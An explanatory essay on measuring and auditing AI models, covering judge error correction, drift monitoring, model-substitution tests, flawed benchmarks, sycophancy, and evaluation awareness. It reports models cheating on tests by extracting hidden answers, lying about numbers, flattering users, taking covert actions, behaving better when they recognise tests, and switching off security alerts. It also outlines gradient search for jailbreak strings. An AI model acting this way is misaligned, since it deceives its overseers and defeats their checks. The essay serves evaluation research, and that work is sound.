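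Suppose that a judge flags 8% of a chatbot's replies as bad. In an earlier comparison with human graders, it caught 80% of the bad replies and cleared 95% of the good ones, so its false alarm rate was 5%. If p is the true share of bad replies:

0.08 = 0.80 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

p = (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04

The judge flagged 8% of the replies, but only 4% are bad. Out of 10,000 replies, 400 are bad, and the judge flags 320 of them. It also flags 480 of the 9,600 good ones, so most of its flags are wrong.

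Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and adds a margin of error that allows for uncertainty about the judge as well as about the chatbot. The uncertainty about the judge can be large. If the catch rate is 80% and the judge flags 8% of replies, the answer depends heavily on the false alarm rate:

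| Judge's false alarm rate | Corrected share of bad replies |
|---|---|
| 2% | 7.7% |
| 4% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 4.0% |
| 6% | 2.7% |
| 8% | 0% |

A developer that measured a 5% false alarm rate on 200 good replies could only be confident that the true rate was between about 2% and 8%, a range that covers the whole table. With 2,000 good replies, the range would narrow to between 4% and 6%, but the corrected share would still be uncertain by a factor of two.

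If nobody has measured the judge's error rates, the 8% figure doesn't limit what the true share of bad replies could be. It could be zero, if the judge wrongly flagged 8% of the replies, or 100%, if the judge missed the other 92%. A second judge trained on similar data may well miss the same bad replies.

A judge whose error rates haven't been measured can still reveal a trend if those rates stay constant. In the example, a rise in flags from 8% to 11% would mean the share of bad replies had doubled from 4% to 8%. But error rates can change when the judge's developer updates it, or when the chatbot starts making a kind of mistake the judge doesn't detect. The same rise in flags would also occur if the share of bad replies stayed at 4% and the judge's false alarm rate went from 5% to about 8%.

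The safest remedy is to have people grade a fresh random sample of replies every month. If they find 4 percentage points fewer bad replies in the sample than the judge does, the developer can subtract 4 points from the judge's figure for all replies. This avoids relying on last year's error rates, but it still takes many human grades. With the judge in the example, even the best way of combining its verdicts with the human grades reduces the number of human grades needed for a given precision by only about 29%, because bad replies are so rare that false alarms obscure much of the information in its verdicts.

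### Checking again and again

Monitoring involves repeated tests, and each one is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a team tests its chatbot every week and raises an alarm at any result that would occur less than 5% of the time if nothing were wrong. Over twenty independent weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the team instead reanalyses all the data collected so far each week, the tests share data, so the chance of a false alarm is only about 25% by the twentieth look. But the chance keeps rising, and a team that never stops looking will certainly raise a false alarm eventually. The team could require stronger evidence at each look, such as a threshold of 0.25% for each of twenty looks. But it would then have to choose the number of looks in advance, and monitoring usually has no planned end.

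A test that takes the form of a running bet avoids this problem. Suppose the team considers an error rate of up to 10% acceptable and wants to know if it has risen to about 20%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. People check replies one at a time, and the team multiplies the stake by a factor that depends on the result:

- for an error: 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2
- for a good reply: 0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 0.889

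If the true error rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the bet loses money on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in a series of fair bets without borrowing, the chance that a stake of 1 ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the stake after every reply, for as long as it likes, and raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

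If the error rate has risen, the stake tends to grow:

| True error rate | Checks needed for an alarm, roughly |
|---|---|
| 30% | 24 |
| 20% | 67 |
| 15% | 780 |

The test is slow at 15% because the team designed its bet for 20%. With a smaller bet, the test would detect small deteriorations sooner and large ones later.

Deterioration also takes longer to detect after a long period of good performance. After 200 checks at an error rate of 10%, the stake has typically shrunk to less than a thousandth of its original size. If the error rate then doubles, an alarm will take about 230 more checks instead of 67. The team can reduce this delay by dividing the stake into twelve equal parts and starting to bet with a new part each month. If the chatbot deteriorates just as the team starts using a new part, that part would have to grow 240-fold to trigger an alarm alone, which takes about 120 checks.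 The 5% guarantee still covers the twelve parts together.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models by betting on differences between a model's outputs and those of an earlier version. In tests on toxic language and translation, the method detected meaningful changes from a few hundred examples. However, the mathematics only protects against false alarms caused by chance. If the checkers become stricter or the sample contains harder questions than before, the stake may grow even though the model hasn't changed.

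### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account, although outsiders cannot verify its figures.

The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished installing the fix on other companies' platforms by September 18.

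On August 25, a wrong setting on one type of server began to corrupt some outputs. A few people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and some code contained obvious errors. Anthropic changed the setting back on September 2. The third fault also began around August 25, when new code exposed an error in the software that prepares Claude to run on Google's chips. For some requests, this error removed the most likely next word from consideration. Since December 2024, a temporary fix for a related problem had hidden the error without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic removed that fix because it believed it had solved the cause of the related problem.

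Users noticed first, and some complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August because the complaints continued and had become more frequent. The number of complaints jumped on August 29, but the company didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change.

The complaints were confusing because the faults affected people unevenly. Once the system sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send that user's next requests there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, while others noticed nothing. A few users can therefore get mostly bad answers even when the average is 0.8%.

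Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline. The company says they were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a faulty model can still finish a test task. For a rough sense of how hard the first fault would have been to find, suppose Claude normally gets 90% of a test's questions right, but only 70% on the wrong server. Sending 0.8% of questions there would lower its score by 0.16 percentage points. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone moves the score by up to about 1.9 points either way. At the peak, when 16% went to the wrong server, the drop would have been 3.2 points. Such a test could detect that, but only if its questions were routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run evaluations continuously on the systems customers use.

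Its privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limit when engineers may read conversations that users haven't reported. This is a real cost of a sensible rule. Complaints that users chose to send, with examples attached, helped the engineers to isolate the faults. They are a good source of leads but a poor measure of how common a problem is, since people complain more once they have heard others complaining. (Training a model to win users' approval creates a different problem.)

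Anthropic also denied that it ever lowers Claude's quality to cope with heavy demand. Customers had no direct way to check this, because they can see the name of the model they are paying for but not what is running on the company's servers.

### Is it still the same model?

Many businesses use models through an API, an online service that takes in text and returns text. The company running the service might substitute a cheaper model or a compressed copy, with or without telling anyone. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models could usually name their family and developer, but not their size or whether they had been compressed. They also found that a hidden instruction could often make models claim to be something else.

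Comparing the text itself works better. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected replies to the same prompts from an API and from a copy of the model that they knew was genuine, then tested whether replies from the two sources differed more than replies from the same source did. With about ten replies per prompt, the test caught a median of 77.4% of altered models at a false alarm rate of 5%. In the summer of 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models. A harmless-looking difference in settings can also change the text, so a flag isn't proof of cheating. But some services' replies differed more from the genuine model's than a completely different model's replies would have.

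Small changes are much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell a model's text from that of a compressed copy, and the programs were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The same kind of program can tell different companies' models apart about 98% of the time. Some APIs report the probability of each word, which gives a tester stronger evidence, but many don't.

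The most blatant substitutions seem to occur among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where their answers come from. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team examined three of them closely and ran a fingerprint test, which compares a model's replies to specially chosen questions with those of known models. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. The team cautions that a fingerprint is evidence but not proof of which model is running, and doesn't extend its findings to the other 14 services.

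A careful cheat would substitute only some of the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tried to detect this while allowing for honest differences in settings. The tester uses a copy of the genuine model to measure each token's surprise, −ln(its probability), and gives each reply a score:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ √(total variance)

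A reply that the genuine model could easily have written scores near 0. An honest provider may use settings that make all its replies a little more or less surprising, so the tester first adjusts the temperature setting until the batch's scores centre on 0. Replies from a substitute model tend to remain surprising after this adjustment. The tester counts the replies that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would explain.

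On 26 honest services, *API-TAIL* had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9%. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Two older methods, including the one from Gao and colleagues, detected nothing in the same comparison once the researchers had raised the methods' thresholds to tolerate honest differences. But in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* caught it no more than 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. The test also usually flagged a provider that openly added its own instructions to customers' prompts. The researchers created the mixtures of answers themselves, so the detection rates may not hold for providers that are trying to avoid the test.

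Outsiders can't run this test on Claude or GPT models because they don't have the weights, but they can still detect whether a model has changed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts on which two possible first words of the response are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the model gives the same word every time.

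Chauvin and colleagues use five such prompts and ask each one three times. If an unchanged model chooses between two words at random, it gives the same word all three times on 25% of prompts, so a single prompt would be unreliable. The chance of this happening on all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. In tests on nine small open models, the method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.61 for the next-best method that used only outputs. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

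The team then watched 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, Together AI's public change log confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. For most of the others, nobody outside the provider knows what changed or whether the answers got better or worse.

This test is good at detecting when a provider replaces a model outright, but it would probably have missed the start of Anthropic's first fault. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a set of 15 requests has only an 11% chance of including at least one misrouted request.

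## Why do good scores sometimes give a false picture?

A customer can confirm that a provider is running the right model and that the model's scores are steady, and still be badly wrong about how capable or safe it is. Scores mislead for several reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model may still detect that it is being tested.

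### Faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have used since August 2024 to show how well their models write software. Each problem comes from a real issue in one of 12 public software projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works and whether the rest of the program still works. OpenAI created the set by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, three per problem, and removing the ones they found faulty.

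By early 2026, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers check each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the problem didn't describe. One problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three that the original programmers had fixed at once.

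The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If those can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it could score at most about 84%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%.

Some models had prior knowledge of the test problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the problem didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's chain of thought showed that it remembered which version of the software had introduced that setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with up to 15 turns for each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems. Developers disclose so little about the overlap between training data and tests that outsiders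 usually have to look for signs like these.

The two faults make each other worse. A good programmer who has never seen a flawed problem will probably fail it, but a model that has memorized the original fix can pass, so passing such a problem is better evidence of memory than of skill.

OpenAI's audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was good at finding tests that reject correct repairs. Tests that accept bad repairs would mostly be among the problems that models passed, which OpenAI didn't check. So the full set may have faults that raise scores as well as faults that lower them.

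OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

### One model, two scores

A sound test can still give very different scores depending on the harness, the software that passes information to a model, records what has happened and carries out the model's actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. In September 2026 the foundation that runs it tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

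The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and summarises the record when it gets too long. These are some of the scores at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
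|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no reasoning in the second harness than with maximum reasoning in the first. The best run in the second harness was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest parts of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, therefore had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

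The company benefits from the higher figure, but its argument is reasonable. Its customers use models with these features switched on, and the people who set the human baseline didn't have to forget their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a truly general AI should manage with it. The Provider Adapter result is more useful for choosing a product, and the Standard one for comparing models from several companies.

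Comparisons become misleading when people mix scores from different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

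The harness also matters when a model is compared with people. OpenAI's launch page quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who described Astra as effectively at human parity on the benchmark. He based this on ARC Prize's tests with the Provider Adapter, in which Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now labels the harness beside every score and publishes its testing code, so readers can at least see which conditions produced a figure.

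### Training on the signal used for checking

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

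OpenAI's tests before release, which covered areas including mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, had generally looked good. The company had also given the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and studied their ratings and habits, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly identified sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy.

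OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

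The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because a model trained to win approval will tend to win it from the test group as well. A sycophantic update may therefore pass more easily than a sound one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since OpenAI used much the same signal as a training target and then as a measure. OpenAI is more cautious about the cause, saying that several changes that had each looked useful alone probably combined to produce the problem, and that user ratings likely amplified it.

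The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the expert testers. He is right about this case, but OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease is only a weak reason to stop one. A clearer lesson is to keep some measures out of training. The testers' impressions may have been useful partly because the new reward signal came from ordinary users rather than from the testers.

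OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over problems with the model's behaviour, even when the ratings look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small changes.

### Cheating

METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than it had for any other public model on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its early submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

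The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

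Each treatment relies on a guess about what Sol would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it couldn't have solved those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as the same as doing the work. Discarding them works only if Sol cheated about equally on tasks it could and couldn't solve, and it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even the lowest estimate could be too high, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success.

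Closing the loophole and running the task again is a better solution when possible. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. A better detection program flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have understated what the model could do. Eleven questions can't show what would happen with Sol, but they show that a model sometimes cheats on problems it can solve.

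METR didn't consider any of its three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It also found the overt cheating reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had been able to see and report it. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

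A model that cheats less on tests may have become more honest, or it may have learned to spot tests. A tester can in principle tell which, because a more honest model should cheat less everywhere, while one that has learned to spot tests should improve mainly in situations that look like tests.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model says, in its answers or its chain of thought, that it suspects a test. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed such awareness about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that a group called Neo Research had also found it in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

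A model's awareness that it is being tested can make a safety measure look more effective than it is. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, tried to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained two models to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the rate at which the models stated that they were being tested also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini.

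Those increases are too small to explain the whole improvement. Even if every additional case of stated awareness had prevented a covert action, this would account for about a sixth of the fall in covert actions in o3 and just over half of it in o4-mini. Unspoken awareness might account for more. The researchers also found that stated awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run aimed at capabilities, so awareness can grow considerably even when developers are training a model for something else.

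To find unspoken awareness of being tested, researchers have to examine a model's internal activity. The newest published figures of this kind are for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gave an AI investigator tools for reading the model's internal activity and had it review transcripts of the model's automated safety tests. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the investigator had linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

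Different measures sometimes give conflicting results. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, describes a model that voiced suspicion more often than its recent predecessors, while an automated audit indicated the opposite. Anthropic believed the audit was wrong. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can currently detect.

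### What awareness does to behaviour

The 43% figure doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2's choices became better or worse. As cheema complains, the system card gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. To find out, a tester has to change how aware a model is and see how its behaviour changes.

Researchers can use a method called steering to suppress the internal activity they associate with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this to Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some tests but remained at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. Awareness of being tested therefore seemed to explain only part of its improvement. Anthropic also suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, in which noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles.

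Steering moderately increased misbehaviour in Opus 4.6. According to a passage from its system card, quoted in an online discussion begun by Ivanov, the rate rose above the normal rate for Opus 4.5 but stayed below the rate for Sonnet 4.5. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so the increase didn't come just from disturbing the model. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises a similar result for Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing the model's awareness of being evaluated made it more willing to help people misuse it, but had little effect on deception or attempts to gain power.

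The results of these experiments are ambiguous. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's suggestion that reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises harmful requests. If so, the same reasoning would occur in real use, and suppressing it would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could test this fairly easily.

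Another method is to tell the model that it is being tested. The researcher peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task that tempted models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* reports that Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

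An AI system that cheats only occasionally can easily produce a few clean runs. Ten independent runs would all be clean about 2% of the time if the cheating rate were 34%, but 48% of the time if it were 7%.

The study was small and quick, and peralice calls it very tentative. peralice also chose the change in wording that had looked most revealing in earlier work. But another result supports the study's finding. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of deliberately tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Yet Fable 5.2 did exploit a real weakness in the grading of an ordinary programming task. peralice concluded that Fable lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly become better at avoiding recognisable traps.

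OpenAI has found the opposite effect. In a study from November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Suspicion of a test appeared in their output in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

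The models' beliefs about the test's purpose appear to have made the difference. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In the second case, they may have done worse because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases matched real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

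OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though its scores didn't accurately measure how well they behaved. Researchers can't yet predict whether a model's awareness of being tested will raise or lower its score, or by how much, and an average may hide effects in both directions.

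### How much evidence is lost

Take again the test that flags 60% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones, where 10% of all models have a hidden fault. Suppose that faulty models learn to recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it now flags only 20% of them. Among 1,000 models, 80 faulty ones and 855 sound ones pass:

chance of a fault after a pass = 80 ÷ (80 + 855) = 8.6%

A pass used to reduce the chance of a fault from 10% to 4.5%, but now it barely reduces it. Yet the published results would look better, because the share of models failing the test would drop from 10.5% to 6.5%. Someone who saw only those results might conclude that developers had started making safer models.

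If awareness instead makes sound models do badly, as in OpenAI's study, failing a test is much weaker evidence that a model is faulty. Suppose the test still catches 60% of faulty models but also flags 30% of sound ones. It flags 60 of the 100 faulty models and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so a flagged model has only an 18% chance of being faulty, compared with 57% before. A developer that investigates every flag would spend most of its time on false alarms.

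### Secret tests and public ones

The usual remedy for memorisation is to keep the questions secret. OpenAI recommends that specialists write more benchmarks privately, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources. It points to its own GDPval, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. If a benchmark has to be public, its makers can put it behind a password or add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find the material and remove it from their training data, but only if they look for it.

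Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI could illustrate the faults in SWE-bench Verified with particular problems, and anyone could check them because the problems and the original repairs were public. If a company had kept the same 500 problems to itself, outsiders would have had only a score and the company's assurance that the tests were sound. Three engineers reviewed each problem in 2024 and still missed dozens of faults, so private review doesn't guarantee that a test is sound. A test can also stop being secret without anyone noticing, since running private questions on a commercial model sends them to its developer.

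ARC Prize's compromise seems better than either extreme. It publishes its testing code and some of its games, but keeps the games for the main score semi-private. That openness helped OpenAI find the problem with the harness, using public games and official game records. The arrangement still requires some trust, because the public games may differ from the others. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, compared with 7.8% in its main result. Test makers could further reduce the need for trust by publishing old questions when they replace them, so that outsiders can check them for faults.

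Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent a model from recognising it by its style. A model can recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test from a suspicious coincidence, such as an email about a colleague's affair arriving just as that colleague plans to replace the model.

### Realistic tests and unlike measures

Developers are therefore trying to make tests resemble real work. Anthropic bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. OpenAI takes anonymised conversations and asks a new model to continue them, while another model imitates the responses of any tools the new model uses. Inconsistencies in those imitated responses can still reveal that the conversation is a test. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers have to keep rebuilding their tests.

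Sometimes the best available choice is to withhold a score. Anthropic did this with scenarios that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. The model's responses identified the scenarios as tests so often that Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour, and it didn't publish them in full. This spared readers a misleading figure but left them unable to judge the evidence themselves.

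Using several kinds of measure helps if awareness doesn't affect all of them. In the example, a model that passes the weakened test has an 8.6% chance of a fault. Suppose a second measure still catches 60% of faulty models, flags 5% of sound ones and makes its errors independently of the test. A model that passes both then has a 3.8% chance of a fault. If faulty models recognise the second measure as easily as the test, so that it also catches only 20% of them, the chance is 7.3%, even if the errors are independent.

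OpenAI runs fixed tests, observes models during training and internal work, and uses AI auditors to search for failures. Real work gives models fewer reasons to suspect a test, and it produces failures that a test designer might not think of. For example, one OpenAI agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. But monitors miss some misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next.

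Auditors can change a task repeatedly until a model misbehaves. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that got in their way and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This method is useful for finding out that a failure is possible, but it is a poor way to estimate how often the failure happens because auditors look for the conditions that produce it.

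Reading transcripts is slower than comparing scores, but it can reveal things that scores don't show. METR's estimates for Sol would have been far too high if nobody had detected the cheating, and GPT-5.2's chain of thought helped reveal that it remembered a benchmark's source material. METR supports OpenAI's practice of not training models to make their chain of thought look better, because such training might teach them to hide their intentions. But a model can still leave out its real reasons, and a reader can misjudge what it writes. When peralice first skimmed the runs the grading software had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the software seemed to be wrong. A closer look at the code showed that Fable had lied about the numbers in it.

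## What access and independence does an auditor need?

An engineer at an AI company can read a model's transcripts and find that it lied about its numbers. An outside auditor can do this only if the company shares the transcripts, so her conclusions depend on what the company lets her see.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a sepsis alarm responds to illness or to doctors' suspicion of it. With output-only access, she can submit the same patient record with and without a lactate test and compare the scores. With access to the model itself, she can check how it treats a missing test. The developer's records would show her how unevenly doctors had ordered the test, and she could ask the engineers whether they had noticed. Submitting paired records may be all she needs, if she thinks to vary the lactate test.

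### What each kind of access can establish

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only query a large language model and see its outputs faces far more possible inputs than anyone could try, and learns little about why a failure happened or how widely it extends.

Access to a model's weights makes it much faster to search for inputs that break its safeguards. Suppose an auditor is looking for a string of 20 tokens that makes a model answer dangerous requests, and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. She can change one token of the string in about a million ways (20 × 50,000). With output-only access, she has to test each change separately. With the weights, she can calculate a gradient, which estimates in a single pass how much each change would help, and then test only the few hundred most promising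 ones. Andy Zou and colleagues used this method in 2023 to find strings that broke the safeguards of several open-weight models. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen, so an auditor without the weights can sometimes search on a similar open model instead. But this doesn't always work, and a failed search on the open model is only weak evidence about the model being audited.

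An auditor with the weights can also retrain the model. If the model refuses to explain how to make a poison, it may lack the information, or it may contain it but have learned to refuse. A little extra training to make the model comply will often show which is the case.

Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, internal test results and other records of how the developer built the model. A developer can grant this without sharing the weights, and auditors can use it to answer different questions. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. An auditor would need the training data and test logs to tell whether the developer trained the model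 to do well on that test.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A question this helps to answer | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send inputs and read the replies | Does the product give dangerous advice when people ask in these 1,000 ways? | A wording that nobody tried |
| Weights and internal activity | Search with gradients, retrain the model, study its activity | Did training remove a dangerous ability or only hide it? | Anything about the company's decisions |
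| Records and staff | Read training data, logs and decisions, and interview people | Did the company follow its own rules when it released the model? | Whatever nobody wrote down or mentioned |

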